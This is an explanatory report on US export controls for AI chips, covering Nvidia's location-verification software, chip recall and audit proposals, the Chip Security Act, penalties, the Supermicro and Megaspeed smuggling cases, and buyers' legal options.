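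### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built its own software for locating chips. In December 2025, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia presented the product as an optional way for customers to monitor the health of their chips. It made the software generally available in May 2026, free of charge, under the name Fleet Intelligence.

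The customer installs a small program on each server. The program sends data on temperature, power use, errors and workload to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program can read this data but cannot change how the chips work. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its internal software. The chip signs measurements of its own state, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

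However, Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but does not provide the same signed proof of their identity. The H100 prototype suggests that the older hardware could provide this proof. For now, the service offers weaker evidence about the Malaysian company's H200s, or those licensed for China, than it would about newer chips.

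On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. The requirement does not cover some foreign owners, such as governments or car makers that run their own chips. Nvidia said it would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

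Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, a modest number given that BIS had approved almost nine times as many for Chinese buyers alone by May. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain exactly how it would check locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalties. It is therefore unclear whether a neocloud that refuses would lose its place in the queue for new chips or face no consequences.

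### Recalling chips at random

BIS could also choose chips at random by serial number and ask their owner to deliver them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would examine the chips and return them. If a chip did not arrive, BIS would investigate or inspect the site.

A small sample is enough to detect a large diversion. If an owner has diverted a share *d* of its chips and BIS recalls *n* of them, then:

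probability that at least one is missing = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If the owner has diverted 10% of its chips, each recalled chip has a 90% chance of being where it should be. The chance that all 22 chips in a sample are there is 0.9²², or about 10%, so a recall of 22 chips has about a 90% chance of revealing that at least one is missing.

| Share of chips diverted | Recalls needed for a 90% chance of finding one missing | Recalls needed for a 99% chance |
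|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 21 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

For a large owner, the sample size hardly depends on how many chips the owner has. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 10% diversion, BIS would need to recall about 22 chips, whether the owner had 20,000 or 200,000. Small diversions require much larger samples. If the Malaysian company had lost 20 of its 20,000 H200s, BIS would have to recall more than 2,000 to have the same chance of noticing.

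Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate the Malaysian company would replace about 90 a year, so a single recall of 22 would add roughly a quarter to that year's work. That is manageable, but the extra work would not be negligible if BIS recalled chips every month. BIS could lend out spare chips during a recall.

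Late deliveries are a bigger problem. If couriers delivered, say, 2% of chips late, an honest owner with 22 chips to deliver would have a 36% chance of missing the deadline for at least one. BIS would have to treat a late chip as a reason to look further, not as proof of diversion.

The programme would need secure storage and trained staff at embassies. It would also need a register of who owns each chip, which BIS does not have. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

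### Who controls the chips?

Exporters already carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, but these mostly involve collecting a company's name, address, accounts and declared affiliations. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters identify the buyer's parent companies, ultimate owners, directors and main shareholders, and the addresses where it will use the chips. The exporter or an auditor would then screen these against US sanctions and export-control lists, probably with commercial software that searches company records for hidden links.

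BIS's November rule makes this work more urgent because a supplier now has to know about the data centre's customers as well as its owners. The checks rely on records whose quality varies a great deal between countries. They also cover the buyer only as it was on the day of the sale, so a Malaysian company that passes in January could have a Chinese parent by June.

An exporter has a commercial reason not to investigate a good customer too closely. Under BIS's guidance, it must follow up warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about them. An independent auditor could check that it has complied. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters upload the audit reports to a BIS database, which would compare them with licences and shipping records and flag large buyers that nobody had checked.

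### What are the chips computing?

The least intrusive check is to compare a customer's declared use with its ordinary business. For example, a small biology laboratory that rents thousands of H200 chips ought to prompt questions. But a front company can choose a plausible line of business, and some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons design, may need too little computing power to be noticed.

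A cloud company can give much better evidence from records that it already keeps for billing. In an audit of rented computing power, it works out how many operations each customer could have performed:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieves. At 40% utilisation, the Chinese developer that rents 757 H200s in Malaysia, just below the threshold of BIS's November rule, would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. At that rate it would take a little over a year to reach 10²⁵, the threshold at which the EU imposes extra duties on a model's developer.

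The November rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, not its total number of operations. An auditor checking compliance would mainly need to see how many chips the cloud company had allocated to each customer, which is simpler than counting operations. But a customer that rents from several unrelated companies may be using far more in total than any one of them can see. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

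None of these records shows what the customer's program does. Software can guess from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Even if the software was right 95% of the time about both training and other jobs, about a third of its warnings would be wrong if 100 of 1,000 jobs were training, because it would flag 95 training jobs and 45 others.

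Electricity use is an even rougher guide. A large AI training run draws a lot of power for weeks, but so does a climate simulation. Power data could help find an undeclared data centre, but they would not identify its customers.

BIS could struggle to enforce its exception for recommender systems. Recommender systems and chatbots both use AI, so software that separates AI training from other work could not distinguish the permitted use from a forbidden one. BIS would probably have to rely on the customer's word, or on an auditor with much deeper access to the customer's programs than most companies would accept.

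### What buyers and Nvidia object to

A buyer may not want Nvidia or the US government to know how busy its data centre is. A competitor could use data on workload and power use to tell when a company was training a new model. Nvidia's program collects only data about the machines, not the customer's files, but that is still more than a location check needs, since the server only has to receive a signed reply and time it. A buyer could reasonably offer the signed reply and withhold the rest.

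Timing checks also raise a security concern because they need an outside connection. Banks and armed forces keep some systems offline so that nobody can attack them over the internet. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports compulsory location checks, approvingly quotes Nvidia's slogan against backdoors and kill switches. The group also notes that data centres without an outside connection could have periodic inspections instead.

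Governments may object for political reasons even if the software is harmless. The Malaysian company owns its chips and keeps them in Malaysia, yet under Nvidia's new policy it may have to prove their location for an American agency's audits. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States hidden access to its chips. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology industry group ITI says allies' fears about American technology are unfounded but warns that tracking requirements would make them worse. It adds that some countries are looking to replace American software with open-source alternatives.

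Other buyers may see checks as a way to get chips sooner. G42 volunteered for extra verification in the UAE after struggling to get approval. A country that BIS suspects of tolerating diversion might prefer a daily location check to a licence application with no predictable end date. But BIS has not promised faster approval in return, so the buyer would give up some privacy for an uncertain benefit.

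Nvidia has commercial reasons to be wary of collecting location data, because customers who distrust its chips could buy from someone else. It may also have a legal reason, because a chip maker is generally not liable when a distributor's customer resells chips unless the chip maker knew of a plan to divert them. Once Nvidia collects location data, it will find it harder to deny knowing.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's engineers seem to have been more confident. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the proposal, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia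 did not comment on his account. But the company announced its compulsory checks less than three weeks later, so the claim that tracking might be infeasible is hard to sustain.

### The Chip Security Act

Foster's proposal, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips from the United States. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

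The bill does not require a particular technology. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version, would have accepted periodic inspections, timing checks with landmark servers, or regular certification by an American company that kept secure control of the chips. Amazon could therefore have certified the chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor would have needed inspections or timing checks. Under a later amendment by Huizenga (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, the Commerce Department would first assess the possible methods and develop incentives for the industry to adopt them.

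The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by November the Senate's version included it and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Support grew after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. Huang returned as chief executive after 11 days.

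On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to include the bill in the final defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still had to pass the package and the President had to sign it before the bill became law. The expected version would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a data centre might be able to comply without sending signals to a landmark server.

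The bill's effect on chips already abroad is uncertain. As introduced, it requires the security mechanism before a chip is exported, reexported or transferred within a country. The requirement would not seem to cover chips that stay with the same owner for the same use. But US rules treat a change of end use as a transfer, so the owner of an older chip might need to add a location check before renting it to a different kind of customer.

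### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

A chip keeps working even after a location check finds that it has moved to China. BIS can investigate the buyer, refuse its next licence or ask the local authorities for help. The Chip Security Act would not change the fact that the chip keeps working. According to the passage that CAIS Action Fund quotes, the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. A chip maker could still add a kill switch voluntarily, so the passage does not support CAIS Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" them.

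Foster wants to go further with a bill he plans to introduce in 2027, which would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Much of the hardware for reliable controls of this kind does not exist yet.

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | Could it stop a chip from working? |
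|---|---|---|
| Signed proof of identity | In use on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips | No |
| Location from reply times | Prototype on the H100; Nvidia has its own version | No |
| Counters of a chip's operations | Present in the H100, but not designed to resist tampering | No |
| Tamper-resistant meter | Proposed | Yes, if it enforces a limit |
| Guard processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip | Proposed | Yes |
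| Thousands of small licence-checking blocks spread across the chip | Proposed | Yes |

The licence-checking blocks would take up little space. Ansari describes a design in which each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Each block would control an essential part of the chip, so tampering with a few would achieve little. The guard processor would be easier to enclose in a tamper-proof case, but if it failed, the whole chip would fail. It could also slow the chip down, though nobody has yet measured by how much.

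A licence to operate would make smuggling much less profitable, since a stolen or diverted chip would be useless once its licence ran out. It would also extend the supplier's control over lawful buyers to the whole life of the chip. The Malaysian company might pay $600 million for 20,000 H200s and then depend on the US government, or on Nvidia acting for it, to keep renewing permission to use them. A trade dispute like the one that paused Britain's technology deal could then threaten computing power that a country had already bought. A software error or a hacker could do the same.

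Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained them. If work began now, that point would come between 2032 and 2034, when most of the H200s in today's data centres will probably be out of service.

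## What happens to those who break the rules?

Until chips can enforce a licence themselves, the US government has to deter smuggling by punishing those responsible. BIS can fine companies and make it hard for them to buy American goods. The Justice Department can prosecute the people involved if it can arrest them.

### Fines, prison and export bans

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* sets out the maximum fines and prison terms.

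| Penalty | Who imposes it | Maximum or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | A court | 20 years per violation |
| Criminal fine | A court | $1 million per violation |
| Civil fine | BIS | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher |
| Denial order | BIS | No part in any export covered by US rules |
| Entity List | A committee of government departments | Suppliers need a licence, which BIS usually refuses |
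| Seizure | Law enforcement | Loss of the chips |

The fixed civil maximum normally rises with inflation every January, but the government cancelled the 2026 increase, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, twice the order's value exceeds that maximum and becomes the limit for any order of seven or more H200s. If someone diverted the Malaysian company's whole order of 20,000, BIS could impose a fine of up to $1.2 billion.

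BIS seldom imposes the maximum penalty, but it did in February 2026, when Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. The equipment had gone to China from South Korea, and BIS concluded that the work done in South Korea had not made it a non-American product. According to Mondaq, the settlement also included audits and a suspended denial order. An active denial order could do more damage than the fine to a company that sells American machines around the world.

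Penalties in small cases can be much lighter. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian company that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes, through distributors, to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS could have fined the company about $6.7 million for 18 violations, but it settled for $1.7 million and suspended the payment.

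A company that reports its own violation before BIS learns of it can expect a lower fine, because BIS's penalty guidelines generally halve the starting amount BIS uses to calculate it. According to Mondaq (2026), prompt disclosure still earns meaningful credit in cases about semiconductors and Chinese companies, which BIS prioritizes.

### When is a seller liable for a resale?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine an exporter that ships goods without a required licence, even by honest mistake. To convict someone of a crime, prosecutors must prove that the person broke the law wilfully.

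When a customer diverts the chips, the original seller is liable only if it had "knowledge" of the plan, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS can infer knowledge if a company ignored the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

Suppose the Malaysian company orders 20,000 H200s for a building with enough electricity for 5,000. A server company that has seen the plans has to ask where the other 15,000 will go. If it ships the order anyway and those chips are later found in China, BIS has a strong argument that the server company knew they would be diverted. But if the building had enough electricity for all 20,000 and the buyer secretly sold the chips a year later, the server company would probably not be liable.

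The Malaysian company would be liable in both cases, because the US government holds that "the law follows the goods". BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, though collecting the money may be difficult. To imprison a foreign reseller, the Justice Department has to arrest them on American soil or persuade another government to hand them over.

### The Entity List

BIS can act against a foreign company without a trial by putting it on the Entity List. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens US national security or foreign policy. According to the Federal Register, an interdepartmental End-User Review Committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

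Once a company is on the US Entity List, suppliers need a licence to sell it goods covered by US export rules. Its owners can get around this by setting up a new company under another name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended that rule for a year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

### The Supermicro case

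In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send Supermicro's AI servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the scheme worked like this:

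1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a South-East Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes.
4. Company-1 sent them on to buyers in China, whom brokers had found.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, and that nobody involved had a licence.

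As the orders grew, Supermicro's own compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment, reports that Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

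Prosecutors say the defendants filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers for a Supermicro audit in August 2025 and a Commerce Department inspection that December. The real servers were allegedly gone before each check. Before the December inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

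Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that Liaw's trial would start on 2 November and that Chang was still a fugitive. Sun's plea does not establish that either man is guilty. The most serious of the original charges carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two carry up to five years each.

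Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the men had deceived the company, and the compliance team's holds and audits partly support that account. But Supermicro could still face a penalty even if its compliance staff were misled. American courts can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's own if the employee was acting partly for its benefit, and one of the accused sat on the board.

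### The Megaspeed investigation

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a press investigation which found that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted for might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's calculations allow that none of them went to China. Megaspeed says that it complies with US export controls.

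The US investigation went slowly, judging by a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments that MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports:

- **2024:** the Commerce Department opened the investigation.
- **May 2025:** it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list. US agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed an executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side.
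- **17 November 2026:** the two departments published this account and promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but announced no charges.

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. The list of six related companies included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. A source quoted in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* said Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted chips.

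If Megaspeed sent chips to China without a licence, it broke the law. Renting them to Chinese companies in Malaysia would have been much harder to call illegal, given BIS's advice on cloud services before November 2026. Apex's advance payment is consistent with an ordinary rental.

Senators from both parties asked why BIS had taken so long, and House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed but the Commerce Department was in charge, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). BIS may have had a good reason to wait, since a public listing can alert suspects and lead them to destroy evidence, but this explanation is less convincing because the suspects had known about the investigation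 since the inspection of June 2025.

Former US official Chris McGuire argued that even listing Megaspeed had "ZERO effect", because BIS had not applied a special version of the foreign direct product rule to the company. Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) explains his concern that Megaspeed could still buy chips made outside the United States unless other US rules covered them. The worldwide version of the rule and the new licence requirements for Singapore and Malaysia do generally cover advanced AI chips.

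Bessent also asked whether Nvidia had known its customer or had sold to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Nvidia's legal position would depend on what it knew before June 2025. Megaspeed's ownership was one possible warning sign, as the research group C4ADS (2026) found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Nvidia had nevertheless made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. This does not prove that Nvidia knew of any diversion.

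### How many chips have smugglers sent to China?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had sent China about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI reached it by averaging two calculations.

One starts with alleged diversions, mostly from indictments and press investigations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of these. Epoch AI reduced the total for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The detection rate makes an enormous difference. For illustration, suppose that 130,000 of the alleged total really arrived:

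| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 160,000 |
| 25% (Epoch AI's central assumption) | 520,000 |
| 10% | 1.3 million |

The other calculation multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for 2024, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. This gave a slightly higher central estimate, 700,000, and an even wider range.

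Earlier estimates were lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) made an estimate for 2024. Its researchers found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but they considered the data unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
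|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The similar results are weaker confirmation than they seem, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six.

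Smuggling has probably brought China far more computing power than licensed H200 sales. The roughly 880,000 H200s that BIS had approved by May 2026 exceed Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, but few arrived. Even if China had received 80,000 by late October, smuggling would have supplied about eight times as much computing power. Before April 2025, China had also lawfully bought H20s with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

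### BIS's resources

BIS is a small agency for this job. In the early 2020s it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad and carried out somewhat more than 1,000 checks on foreign recipients a year. Those checks covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals.

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, less than the value of the servers that the Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted in about three weeks. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the money would fully close the gap, and note that BIS also has outdated technology. More inspectors would help, but they would also need time to test the machines, because the Supermicro case involved replicas.

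### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Other governments can search premises and arrest people where US agents have no power to do so. But they generally enforce their own laws, which may allow some things that US rules prohibit.

In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and Fortune (2025) reports that the government did not know where they ended up. A fraud charge concerns whether someone lied to a supplier, so Singapore could bring the case without enforcing American export controls. Singapore also helped US agents inspect Megaspeed.

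Malaysia formed a task force in March 2025 after the United States asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, its trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips, which gave its officials a domestic law to enforce. The law's value depends on how often they physically inspect shipments.

Taiwan has recently been the most active of the three in bringing charges. Investigators searched six people's homes in connection with the Supermicro servers, and prosecutors later indicted nine more people over smuggled Nvidia B300s, according to Tom's Hardware. Supermicro said it had cooperated and that nobody had raided its offices.

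China does not prohibit the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so a dealer in Shenzhen can advertise them openly. US enforcement therefore concentrates on the supply routes outside China.

### Does enforcement deter smuggling?

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times their original price. Suppose a broker buys $100 million worth of servers and sells them in China for $150 million. If the broker had a 25% chance of paying the maximum civil fine of $200 million, the expected fine would be $50 million, which would cancel out the profit. If the servers sold for $200 million, the broker would still expect to make $50 million after the fine.

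The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, has called the current fines insufficient. But higher fines would mainly affect companies that can pay, and would do little to deter those like Hao Global, a Texas firm that a US attorney described as a shell with "virtually no assets". Its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in a $160 million scheme, the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Officials seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and said they had stopped about $100 million more from leaving the country.

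The threat of prison probably deters people more if they live in the United States or travel there. The joint statement on Megaspeed lists 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Most of the known cases are recent, so it is too early to tell whether they have discouraged others.

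Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled in 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. The restrictions caused part of the increase, because Chinese companies turned to smugglers when they could no longer buy H20s. Epoch AI thinks the breakup of several large smuggling networks may have reduced the flow since then.

### Enforcement and trade talks

BIS added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the United States held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT during that time. The pause began around the time of a trade truce with China, and it is hard to believe that no company deserved listing for 13 months. When BIS resumed, it listed companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but none in China.

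The US government has sent mixed signals about the chips. On 8 December 2025, the day President Trump announced the H200 sales to China, prosecutors announced the Hao Global case and warned that H100s and H200s could help to design weapons. The two decisions are legally compatible, because licensed sales come with checks on the buyer that smuggling avoids. But a Malaysian minister might reasonably ask why Malaysian police should spend months looking for chips that the US is willing to sell to China.

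## What can a buyer do when promised access is withheld?

A buyer that obeys every rule can still lose its chips if BIS refuses the licence, revokes it or takes too long to decide. The buyer can sue, ask its own government to complain or bargain, claim money from the seller, or find computing power elsewhere. Lawsuits have achieved little so far. Bargaining has worked better, but only for governments that have something Washington wants.

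### Suing BIS in American courts

People harmed by a US agency can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a court can overturn an arbitrary decision or order the agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. The Export Control Reform Act, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, exempts BIS from those provisions except in certain cases, such as civil penalties. The Malaysian company therefore could not use this kind of lawsuit to challenge a refusal, or to force a decision after waiting a year. The Export Control Reform Act also lets BIS change its rules without first publishing a draft for comment.

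It could still claim that BIS had acted ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal powers. Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, tried this after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2020 over forced labour, which the company denied. It argued that the act allowed listings for threats such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, but not for human rights abuses. A federal appeals court ruled against the company. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, explained that such a claim succeeds only if:

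- Congress has not expressly ruled out this kind of review,
- the challenger has no other way to get its claim reviewed, and
- the agency has plainly broken a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

The court repeated an earlier description of these claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", an American football term for a desperate long throw. It also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever be enough to support such a claim, so a missed licensing deadline probably would not be enough.

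In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) considers this a particular concern for agencies such as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which relies on broad terms like "national security". The ruling probably helps a buyer who is refused access very little, because a claim that an agency acted ultra vires (beyond its legal powers) needs a clear prohibition, which an ambiguous statute does not contain.

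The 25% charge on H200 sales to China may be easier to challenge. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the act's ban on licence fees is the kind of specific prohibition that earlier challengers lacked, and that courts can also hear constitutional claims. Chinese buyers could sue as customers of a taxed supplier, though Dong thinks they are highly unlikely to want to. A successful suit could remove the charge, but a court would not order BIS to keep issuing licences without it.

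The government can also end a case by withdrawing its order. On 12 June 2026 BIS ordered the AI developer Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from foreign nationals. Anthropic switched them off for all customers the same day, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion, a Californian company with software developers in Canada, sued the US government later that month. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case in early July, days after news that the government had rescinded the order. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but Anthropic was already working with the administration to resolve the matter.

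A company may at least be able to find out why BIS acted against it, because the exemption does not cover the Freedom of Information Act. In October 2025 a judge ruled that BIS had not justified withholding records about its listing of the Chinese memory maker YMTC, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025).

### Complaining to the World Trade Organization

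Only governments can bring cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so the Malaysian company would have to persuade Malaysia to bring one. Malaysia could rely on Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which forbids members to restrict exports, including through export licences, except by duties, taxes or other charges.

The United States would answer with Article XXI, the national-security exception. This allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or comes during a war or "other emergency in international relations". In the US view, each country judges for itself whether it meets these conditions. Pagán (2023), the US ambassador to the WTO, wrote that national security issues are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution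 by WTO dispute settlement".

A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way through Russia to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia replied that the panel had no power to examine its use of the exception. The panel decided that it did, and divided the judgement between itself and the country:

- The panel decides, from the facts, whether there is a war or other emergency.
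- The country defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith.
- The country decides what is necessary to protect them, but its measures must have a plausible connection to the emergency.

Russia still won, because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014. In a chip case, the United States could point to its rivalry with China and the military uses of AI. Its relations with Malaysia would be harder to describe as an emergency, so it would probably have to argue that chips sold there could end up with the Chinese military.

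China began a case at the WTO over the chip controls on 12 December 2022. It accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far (Kanth, 2022, *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*). The first step is consultations between the two governments. The United States let Taiwan join the consultations but refused Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

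China could have asked for a panel after 60 days but does not appear to have done so. The US trade representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still listed the case as pending in January 2026, with nothing new since February 2023.

China may have seen little point in continuing. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A country that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the ruling without legal force. The United States did this after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022. WTO members had agreed in June 2022 to aim for a fully working system by 2024, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI, but they missed the target.

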